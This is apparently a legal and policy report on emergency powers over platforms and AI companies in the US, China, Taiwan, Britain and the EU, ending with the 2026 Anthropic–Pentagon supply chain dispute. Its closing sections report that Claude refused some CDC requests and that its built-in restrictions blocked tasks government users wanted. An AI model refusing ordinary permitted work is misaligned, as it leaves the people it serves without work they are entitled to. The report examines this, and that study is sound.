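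Agencies may not use section 702 to target Americans, or anybody inside the United States. But if an American writes to a foreign target, the agencies collect that message too and can search for it later without a warrant. Other laws govern the data that platforms hold about Americans. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), for example, the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a mobile phone company.

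In November 2007, before section 702 existed, the government sent Yahoo surveillance directives under a temporary law, the Protect America Act. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that warrantless surveillance violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the surveillance court found the directives lawful on 25 April 2008 and ordered Yahoo to obey. The court refused to suspend the order during Yahoo's appeal, and the company began to comply on 12 May under threat of contempt, more than three months before the appeal was decided.

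Yahoo lost in a three-judge appeals court on 22 August 2008. Selya (2008), writing for the court in *In re Directives to Yahoo! Inc*, accepted that the company could argue on behalf of its customers. This mattered because the customers did not know about the surveillance and could not sue. But the court held that the government needs no warrant to gather foreign intelligence from agents of foreign powers abroad. It reasoned that this purpose goes beyond ordinary crime control and that waiting for warrants could cause the agencies to lose information. In January 2009 the court published a censored version of the ruling that left out Yahoo's name.

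In April 2024, after the surveillance courts had ruled that a certain kind of technology company was not covered by the law, Congress extended the duty to assist to any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. The Brennan Center argues that the new wording covers almost any American business, since nearly all of them have computers and wireless routers. A business that could not pick out one target's messages might have to let the NSA use its equipment directly.

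The Senate Intelligence Committee disagreed in a statement in the Congressional Record, *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024). It said the change was only for the kind of company in the court case, and that the number of such companies was "extremely small". The Justice Department promised to give Congress a classified list of them and to report every six months. These promises are useful, but a later administration could abandon them without changing the law. Large social media platforms already had to assist under the old definition, so the change matters more to companies such as the owners of data centres.

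Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after two short extensions, but the surveillance did not stop. The surveillance court had approved new procedures on 17 March, and the law lets collection continue for the full year of that approval. Companies therefore still have to hand over material, as Michigan Public (2026) reported on the day of the lapse. In 2024, two companies privately warned that they would stop complying if the law lapsed, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

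That would be risky for a company. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) points out that a company that refuses a valid directive risks fines of $250,000 a day or more, while one that obeys keeps its protection from lawsuits. The Yahoo case supports this reading, because the court enforced directives issued under the Protect America Act even though the Act had expired in February 2008.

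In November, supporters of the programme were trying to renew it before a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses takes over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects a renewal next year to produce "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms and have long sought a warrant requirement. If Congress does nothing, the government's authority to collect under the present approval ends on 17 March 2027.

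### A forced change of owner

In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. If it did not, American companies could no longer distribute or host the app after that date. An app store that continued to offer TikTok risked a penalty of $5,000 for each user who obtained or updated the app through it. For all 170 million users, that would come to $850 billion.

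The government justified the law by arguing that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans and to secretly manipulate what they saw. According to Middle Tennessee State University, the appeals court applied a demanding test and still upheld the law on both grounds. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court also upheld the law, on narrower reasoning and without a dissent.

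The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They applied a more lenient test because the concern about data had nothing to do with what anyone said on TikTok. Under that test, the government had to show that the law served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Keeping a hostile state from gathering sensitive data on 170 million people met the first requirement. On the second, the justices noted that TikTok could continue under a different owner, and they deferred to the government's view that a security agreement with the company would not be enough.

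TikTok argued that the government's other reason for the law, preventing covert manipulation, was really an objection to content. The Court avoided ruling on this by concluding that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone. Ballotpedia's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* quotes the Court's reference to "well-supported national security concerns" about data collection and TikTok's relationship with a foreign adversary. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's argument about manipulation. He observed that what some people call covert manipulation, others may consider editorial discretion.

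The sale took another year. TikTok went offline for part of a weekend, and on 20 January 2025 President Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law. He renewed that instruction several times, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. On 22 January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American directors took over the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent stake that can bring a company under the law.

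The new venture licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrains it on American users' data. Critics doubted that this separated the two companies enough to satisfy the law, which forbids an American successor from cooperating with the former owner on running the algorithm. But the president decides whether a sale qualifies under the law, and Trump had approved this one in September 2025.

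The ruling would give a president little help against an American-owned platform. The Court's reasoning depended on a foreign adversary's control over the data, and the law applies only to companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. To force Meta to sell Instagram during a war, the government would need a different statute and a reason other than objections to what people posted there.

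### One company with a platform and an AI laboratory

Several companies own both a platform and a frontier AI laboratory. Meta owns Facebook and develops AI models. SpaceX, which builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, bought xAI in February 2026. xAI develops the chatbot Grok and already owned the platform X. If the United States were at war and officials wanted help from an American-owned company with all of these businesses, no single power would cover the whole company.

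| Part of the company | Most plausible power | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and access to the standard AI model | Priority order under the Defense Production Act | The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| Satellite network | Section 706, as radio stations | Free speech claims if a closure cuts off ordinary users |
| Platform's servers | Section 706, as wire facilities | Servers may not count as wire facilities |
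| Messages and chatbot conversations of foreigners abroad | Section 702 | Agencies may not target Americans or anyone in the country |
| Ranking of posts | None that is clear | The First Amendment |
| Ownership | None without a foreign adversary's control | Congress would have to pass a new law |

The satellites are the easiest target because section 706 has always covered radio and the president could use that section in any national emergency. The chatbot probably comes under section 702 as well. Even before Congress widened it in 2024, that law covered companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, and a chatbot company sells both. A directive could make the company hand over a foreign officer's conversations with the chatbot, but not the model's weights, because they are not anybody's communications.

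A company's AI lab and its social media platform are harder to separate if they share computers. To fill a priority order for 30,000 chips, the company might take them from the servers that rank the platform's posts, which would give millions of people a slower or cruder feed. The company would have a weak free speech claim if it could have taken the chips from elsewhere. Its claim would be stronger if officials insisted on those servers after a week of posts criticising them, because a judge could infer that the order was punishment for the posts.

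The conflict is more serious when the military and a social media feed use the same model. X has been moving towards letting Grok choose what users see. If the Pentagon ordered a change to such a model for military planners, it could also alter the news that civilians read. The company could then argue that the order interfered with its feed, even if no official had considered the feed. Officials could avoid the problem by asking for a separate military copy, which costs little to make, and a judge would want to know why they had not.

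A company that owns both a social media platform and an AI laboratory could reduce its exposure to emergency orders by putting them in separate subsidiaries with their own servers and models. A court could then more easily limit an order to the subsidiary that officials need. But the company would lose much of the benefit of owning both, since the laboratory trains its models on the platform's data and builds the platform's ranking system.

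## How China, Taiwan, Britain and the European Union mobilise technology companies

In American law, several statutes cover different parts of a company that has both a platform and an AI laboratory, and some of its activities fall under no clear emergency power. China has a single mobilisation law whose provisions cover equipment, data, software and online platforms. This difference does not by itself show that China can command its AI companies while a democracy has to persuade them. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) contrasts the American military's limited use of the best models with a "tight integration" between Chinese AI companies and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A statute is poor evidence for that claim, because the claim is about what companies do in practice.

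### China's mobilisation law

China passed its National Defense Mobilization Law in 2010 and revised it for the first time on 28 August 2026, with effect from 1 October. The revised law defines mobilisation as measures that "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities" to counter threats to the state, in the translation in China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

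The legislature's Standing Committee decides whether to mobilise all or part of the country, and the president then issues the order. The 2010 text, translated in Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), allowed mobilisation when sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security was threatened. The revision adds "development interests" without defining them. Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, thinks this could cover foreign sanctions or export controls. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can use the law's measures before the Standing Committee decides, while reporting to it. The measures must end once the threat has gone, but the law sets no deadline.

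The revision also puts the commission that coordinates mobilisation under the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Polish research institute OSW concludes in *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026) that this in effect removes state bodies from the decision to mobilise. The revised law still formally leaves that decision to them, though they were never likely to defy the Party. OSW describes the revision as long-term preparation for a possible conflict with the United States and sees no sign that it is part of a plan for an imminent attack.

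In peacetime, companies must answer surveys of what they could contribute, according to the official text in the People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Those with military research, production or repair tasks must also keep reserves of the technology, data and software they would need. After mobilisation, anyone who supplies such a company with technology, data or software must serve it before other customers. This resembles an American priority order, but the Chinese law names data and software and the Defense Production Act (DPA) does not.

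Another peacetime provision resembles compelled alteration. Officials and the military draw up a catalogue of important products, which must meet defence requirements and have defence functions. The authorities consult the military before a listed product's design is final. If they listed a frontier model, its developer might have to build in a military function from the start, even without a declaration of mobilisation.

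The provisions on technology do not mention AI. A new article commits the state to developing mobilisation forces in "emerging fields". China Military Online's *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026) quotes Xu Kui, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, who lists AI among these fields. Li Weihai, a law professor in Beijing, adds that the revision extends mobilisation to data, the allocation of computing power and network defence. Their remarks suggest how officials may read the law, but the new article imposes no duty on companies.

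A new article on data in China's National Defense Mobilization Law tells the state to collect data closely related to mobilisation "according to law", so officials may need a more specific power to make a particular company hand it over. Some foreign readings go further than the text, including Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), which claims that the article lets the state collect anything closely related to mobilisation from any Chinese entity. Datenna sells research on Chinese companies' military links, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the risk.

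The state can also take property. Under the 2010 law, all citizens and organisations "must accept the requisition of civilian resources", as quoted in SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*. Requisition is temporary, but Kwiatkowski points out that the revision adds expropriation, which lets the state keep what it takes. He finds no exemption for foreign companies. The National People's Congress's draft revision (2026), published in April, defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. That definition easily covers a data centre but fits model weights less well, much as the American wartime law on seizing plants would.

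Kwiatkowski welcomes the new promise of "fair and reasonable" compensation, although China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) already contains the same promise for "direct economic losses". Under that formula, an AI company might recover the cost of damaged servers but not the value of customers lost to a rival.

Article 72 is the most important addition to the Chinese law for platforms. It requires the authorities, after mobilisation, to publish official information, manage communication platforms and act against people who spread false information about mobilisation. The law does not define "false". The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets a platform choose its own measures in a crisis.

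A company could in theory go to court. China's Administrative Litigation Law allows suits over requisition and compensation decisions, but not over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, so a judge could consider the price of a requisitioned data centre but not the decision to mobilise. The April draft also suspended legal proceedings that could not run normally because of mobilisation. Chinese courts work under Party leadership, and a judge would have little reason to obstruct a wartime order. Under the draft, officials could fine a company that refused to comply and force it to do so. Under the criminal law, serious wartime refusals of military orders carry up to five years in prison, or more if the consequences are grave.

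### The National Intelligence Law

Foreign governments worry more about Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, because it applies without mobilisation. In a common translation, it requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" and to keep what they learn secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Neither article requires a judge's approval or defines support.

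Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, used an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun to argue that Chinese law could not make it install back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the opinion treated the statutes as if they limited what the Party could do. Clarke's reply is persuasive on the risk to a foreign customer, who needs to know what would happen if the authorities insisted. It also means that people who quote Article 7 as proof of Chinese control are relying on the wrong evidence, because its wording matters little if the Party can get its way without a statute.

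Even read broadly, the article covers only intelligence work. The government could use it to demand a foreign official's conversations with a chatbot, but would need a contract or the mobilisation law to have a company train a model that selects targets for the army.

China's recent AI legislation adds no general duty to work for the military. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen AI ethics rules and safety supervision, according to Xinhua (2025).

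### Military-civil fusion in practice

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian industry and research useful to the armed forces, and military technology useful to the economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Officials now more often speak of an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". That phrase appears in the revised mobilisation law and in a chapter heading of the draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026—2030年）规划纲要*, 2026). The policy works largely through subsidies, shared technical standards and easier access to military contracts.

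Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, concludes that Chinese law treats a model such as Kimi K3, made by the private company Moonshot, as a "mobilizable asset". This fairly describes the model's legal position once the state has mobilised. It does not show that Moonshot has done anything for the PLA, and Hoffman presents no evidence that it has.

Procurement records are better evidence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership, although state-owned defence groups still led the market. Private companies therefore do a good deal of military AI work in China. But these companies had sought the work, and many specialised in drones, satellite analysis or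 speech recognition, so the records are weak evidence of whether a developer of frontier models could refuse such work.

The military can also use a company's model without the company's help. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence services and that its name appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a contractor could install a model and mention it in a bid without the company's knowledge. Researchers linked to the PLA had already built a military chatbot on Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had published, and that did not show that Meta worked for China. The official's claim may still be true, but proving it would take evidence of custom work or technical support.

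Documented refusals are rare, and the clearest one concerned consumer credit rather than the military. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, were refusing to give their customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. Large companies could evidently resist an official demand for a time. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and then ordered it to restructure. By September 2021 Ant's consumer credit business was sharing its data with the central bank.

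"Tight integration" therefore reasonably describes some Chinese suppliers, but it is unproven for the country's leading model developers. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2021, argued that American officials often mistook Beijing's ambitions for results, and that private companies still found the defence market hard to enter. The later procurement data suggest that entry has become easier, which makes compulsion less necessary, since a government with hundreds of willing private suppliers seldom has to order a reluctant one to help.

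### Taiwan

Taiwan faces the most direct military threat of the four. An unnamed official told the Taipei Times that China was building "offensive resilience", while Taiwan was working on the resilience of its whole society (*China revises mobilization law for 'national unification'*, 2026).

Taiwan's All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act of 2001 separates preparation from mobilisation. In peacetime, ministries plan, survey supplies and facilities, and hold drills, for which they can requisition private property such as vehicles, with compensation. Mobilisation begins only when the president issues an emergency decree under the constitution. The cabinet must approve the decree, and the president must submit it to the legislature within ten days. The decree lapses at once if the legislature rejects it.

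In Taiwan, an AI company's wartime duties would depend largely on the president's emergency decree. The closest precedent is the six-month emergency decree that President Lee Teng-hui issued after the earthquake of September 1999. It let officials requisition vacant land, empty houses, vehicles and aircraft. In 2002 the constitutional court held that such a decree should set out its measures in as much detail as possible, and that the legislature must approve any supplementary rules. A decree that told technology companies to obey the defence ministry without specifying measures would be hard to reconcile with that ruling.

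In February 2023 the defence ministry proposed to put more of these powers into the Act in advance. Its draft would have required media companies and online platforms to cooperate with information controls during mobilisation. It would also have widened the collection of personal data, including data on students aged 16 and over. False information about mobilisation would have been punishable by up to three years in prison. Critics feared censorship and suspected that the government wanted to send teenagers to war, which the ministry denied. The ministry withdrew the draft in early March, within about two weeks of publishing it.

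The ministry's concern was reasonable, because China could flood Taiwanese platforms with false surrender notices in the first hours of an attack, when there would be little time to draft rules. But the ministry was asking a country that had been under martial law until 1987 to accept a vague offence and broad controls over the media in peacetime. Since then the government has put more visible effort into planning and exercises. In 2024 President Lai Ching-te set up a whole-of-society resilience committee that includes business and civic groups. A notice passed on by National Taiwan Normal University, NTNU (2026), announces mobilisation guidelines for 2027 and 2028 and this year's urban resilience drills.

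### Britain

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament. An emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The emergency must have happened or be about to happen, and the regulations must be necessary and urgently needed. The monarch makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if waiting for the monarch would take too long.

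The Act expressly allows regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". Regulations can also protect communication systems and create offences, but they cannot require anyone to do military service. Every provision must be proportionate to the emergency and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which usually requires compensation when the state takes property.

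Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones if the emergency continues. Courts can also strike the regulations down.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If a cyberattack shut down hospital networks and DeepMind's model could find the flaw faster than anyone else, regulations could probably require the company to give hospitals priority or have its engineers help. Disruption to health services counts as damage to human welfare, and a short order to repair them would be easy to defend as proportionate. Ministers would have less success with a demand like the Pentagon's of February 2026, because a disagreement over contract terms is not an emergency and the armed forces were already using the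 product.

A wartime order to retrain a model is more difficult. The Act's wording is broader than the DPA's, because regulations made under it can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, so the government would not have to argue that retraining was a "service" or an "allocation". But the order would have to be proportionate, and it might expire before the company had finished the work. Some servers and staff might also be abroad, beyond the practical reach of a British court.

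No government has used Part 2. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act, which Parliament passed in March 2020 within a week of its introduction. In May 1940 Parliament took one day to pass a law letting the government require people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at its disposal. A British government with a majority can therefore obtain a new power almost as quickly as it can use an old one. It can also have Parliament cancel a right to compensation retroactively. In 1964 the country's highest court held that the Burmah Oil company was entitled to compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from Japan. Parliament passed an Act the following year to cancel that right, which the US Congress could not do under the Takings Clause.

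For surveillance, ministers do not need an emergency, since they can serve technical capability notices in ordinary times.

### The European Union

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied since 29 May 2026. Member states wanted it after some of them blocked mask exports to their neighbours during the pandemic. The Council, made up of national ministers, can declare an emergency in the single market for up to six months at a time, on a proposal from the European Commission.

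The Commission may then send a company a priority-rated request to make or supply goods on an official list of crisis-relevant products. This is much weaker than an American rated order, because the company may decline. If it accepts, it must put the request ahead of its other contracts, at a fair price, and the law protects it from claims by customers who have to wait. The Commission can fine a company that accepts a request and then deliberately ignores it. The Commission's original 2022 proposal would also have let it fine companies that refused without good reason.

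Priority-rated requests would be of little use against an AI developer because they cover goods, and access to a model on the developer's servers is a service. The Act also excludes semiconductors, which are covered by the European Chips Act of 2023. That law allows compulsory priority orders, mainly for factories that have received special status or public support. The EU can therefore compel a chip maker in some circumstances, but it has no equivalent power over a company that trains a model on the chips.

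In the EU, it is mainly up to the member states whether to compel companies to help with defence, because the EU treaties leave national security to them. Since 2023 the French government has been able to requisition any person, company, goods or services by a decree of the Council of Ministers. It can do so when there is a current or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, to the population or territory, or to certain other interests, including defence commitments to allies. Mistral, the best-known European developer of language models, is based in Paris. Because the law explicitly covers services, the government would not have to argue that Mistral's model was a manufactured product, but it might still struggle to show that a particular change to the model was "necessary" to meet the threat.

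### Can China command its AI companies while democracies cannot?

| | China | Taiwan | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who triggers it** | Standing Committee of the legislature; cabinet and Central Military Commission first if urgent | President, with cabinet approval | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Council, on a Commission proposal |
| **What firms must do** | Give priority to military suppliers, accept requisition, follow platform controls | Take part in surveys and drills; wartime duties depend on the decree | Whatever the regulations require, except military service | Nothing, unless they accept a request |
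| **Compensation** | "Fair and reasonable", for direct losses | Paid for drills; otherwise depends on the decree | Optional under the Act, usually required by human rights law | Fair price |
| **Court review** | Of requisition and payment, not of the decision to mobilise | Constitutional court can review a decree | Courts can strike down regulations | EU courts |
| **Time limit** | None fixed | None fixed; lapses if the legislature rejects it | 30 days, renewable | Six months, renewable |

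The claim is wrong about democracies' laws as written. Britain and France can compel companies under powers worded at least as broadly as China's, and Taiwan's president could do so by decree. Only the EU's own emergency law depends on consent. Chinese law does give a company less protection, because it has a vague trigger, no deadline and no independent judge. It also reaches further into peacetime, through the surveys and the product catalogue.

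China has not publicly ordered a national mobilisation under the 2010 law or its revision, and no order to an AI developer under either the mobilisation law or the intelligence law is publicly known. The best-documented order to a frontier developer in 2026 came from the US Commerce Department, whose licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off two models. In both countries, most military AI work that outsiders can document began with a contract.

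That comparison makes China look better than it should, because its record is less open. Anthropic could publish its objections, keep selling to other customers and sue the government. Apple could challenge a British notice before a tribunal, even though ministers tried to keep the notice secret. The revised Chinese law requires companies to protect state secrets they learn through mobilisation work, and the intelligence law has a similar rule. If a Chinese laboratory had refused an order, people outside the country would probably not have heard about the order or the refusal.

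## Pressure without a formal order

A government can often get what it wants from a company without issuing an order that a judge could examine. In informal compulsion, officials threaten to use one power or punish a refusal with another. The Pentagon did both to Anthropic in 2026. It threatened to issue an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) but never did, and it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk when the company refused its terms.

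Government pressure becomes compulsion when officials threaten a penalty that no ordinary customer could impose, such as prosecution or a ban on dealing with the government's other suppliers. If the Pentagon only tells a developer to accept its terms or lose the contract, that is hard bargaining, because the developer risks losing one customer, as it would with any large buyer.

### Persuasion and coercion

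American courts have drawn the line between persuasion and coercion mainly in free speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it reminded distributors of its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats".

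In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, offered after a 2018 school shooting to treat the insurer Lloyd's leniently over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. Vullo could criticise the NRA and urge insurers to drop it, but she could not use her regulatory power over its business partners to punish it for its views. The justices considered Vullo's wording and tone, her authority over Lloyd's, whether Lloyd's perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing.

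In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they had no standing to sue because they could not trace the removal of their own posts to pressure from particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts and had begun doing so before much of the contact took place. The Court therefore did not decide whether the pressure was coercive. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought it was subtler than Vullo's but no less coercive.

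These cases protect speech, so they would not help a developer whom officials had bullied into giving the army priority on its servers, even if that pressure exceeded the officials' legal powers. The Supreme Court has also held since 1996 that officials may not end a government contract to punish the contractor's speech on public matters, unless the government's interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's right to speak. Anthropic's lawsuit relied on the law against retaliation.

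### The presidential ban and the two designations

On 27 February, the day after Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, President Trump told every federal agency on Truth Social to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. If Anthropic did not help with the transition, he wrote, it would face "major civil and criminal consequences". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the supply chain designation and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces both posts.

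The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, signed a four-page memo on the risks the company posed. Hegseth made the formal designation the next day under two statutes, which are worded differently and under which challenges go to different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
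|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who might cause the harm** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What it covers** | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| **Where a company sues** | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| **Ruling in 2026** | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September), rehearing requested |

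Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. The government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, but he had not withdrawn it by late August.

### The March injunction and the April refusal

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

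In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. The panel called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later, weighing only the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they saw no sign that the case had silenced the company, and they cited evidence that its refusal had won it new customers.

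Suspending the designation would have made the military keep working with "an unwanted vendor" of critical AI services during the war with Iran. The judges gave that more weight than "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

The Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills despite the Korean War, but that case involved taking over private property, whereas Hegseth wanted to stop buying a product. Courts are understandably reluctant to choose an army's suppliers. That reasoning is less convincing for contractors, whom the designation also barred from using Claude on Pentagon work. If a contractor uses Claude to help write a logistics program, the Pentagon deals with the contractor, not with Anthropic.

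The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The victory was narrower than that, since the judges had not decided whether the designation was lawful. They expedited the case because Anthropic's challenge was substantial.

### The finding of retaliation

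Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government argued that a contract dispute involves no speech. Lin rejected this because Amodei had publicly debated how far the state should use AI for surveillance and war, which is a matter of public concern.

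The officials' own words were the main evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A company's press statements have little bearing on whether its software is safe, so the memo made the government's case harder to defend.

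The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin found that it had not proved this. The two usage limits had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until after the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

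Lin also found three faults in the designation itself. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she held that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. The law requires the Pentagon to explain why milder measures would fail, and it had not done so. The Pentagon's own rules required the risk assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael had written it while he was also the negotiator. Anthropic also had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to reply before the government acted, and had received neither.

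However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and confirmed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the government was expected to fight the ruling.

### The government's case on reliability

The government argued that it could not rely on Anthropic as a supplier. At a hearing in July, its lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware. Anthropic also replaces its models regularly, so the Pentagon would have to trust each new version. Michael said the company's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could not reasonably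 accept that in a battle.

Officials also cited two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business. He objects to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

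The evidence undercut some of these concerns. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave uncontested evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's claim. The public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the military operation.

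The government then argued that a future version of Anthropic's model might contain hidden changes. That danger is real, but the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The technical safeguards in OpenAI's agreement can also stop a model from doing what a soldier asks. Opacity and built-in restrictions are therefore good reasons to test every supplier's models rather than single out one supplier.

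The D.C. Circuit nevertheless sided with the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the court's opinion, which Rao joined. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, they noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted. They found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk under section 4713, and held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance such risks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

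The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the officials' motive. Section 4713 covers interference by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that they had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. These findings may differ partly because Lin was also judging the president's ban and the attempted boycott. A federal housing agency had stopped using Claude under the ban, which is hard to explain by worries about the battlefield.

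On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

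### Whether a supplier can be both dangerous and essential

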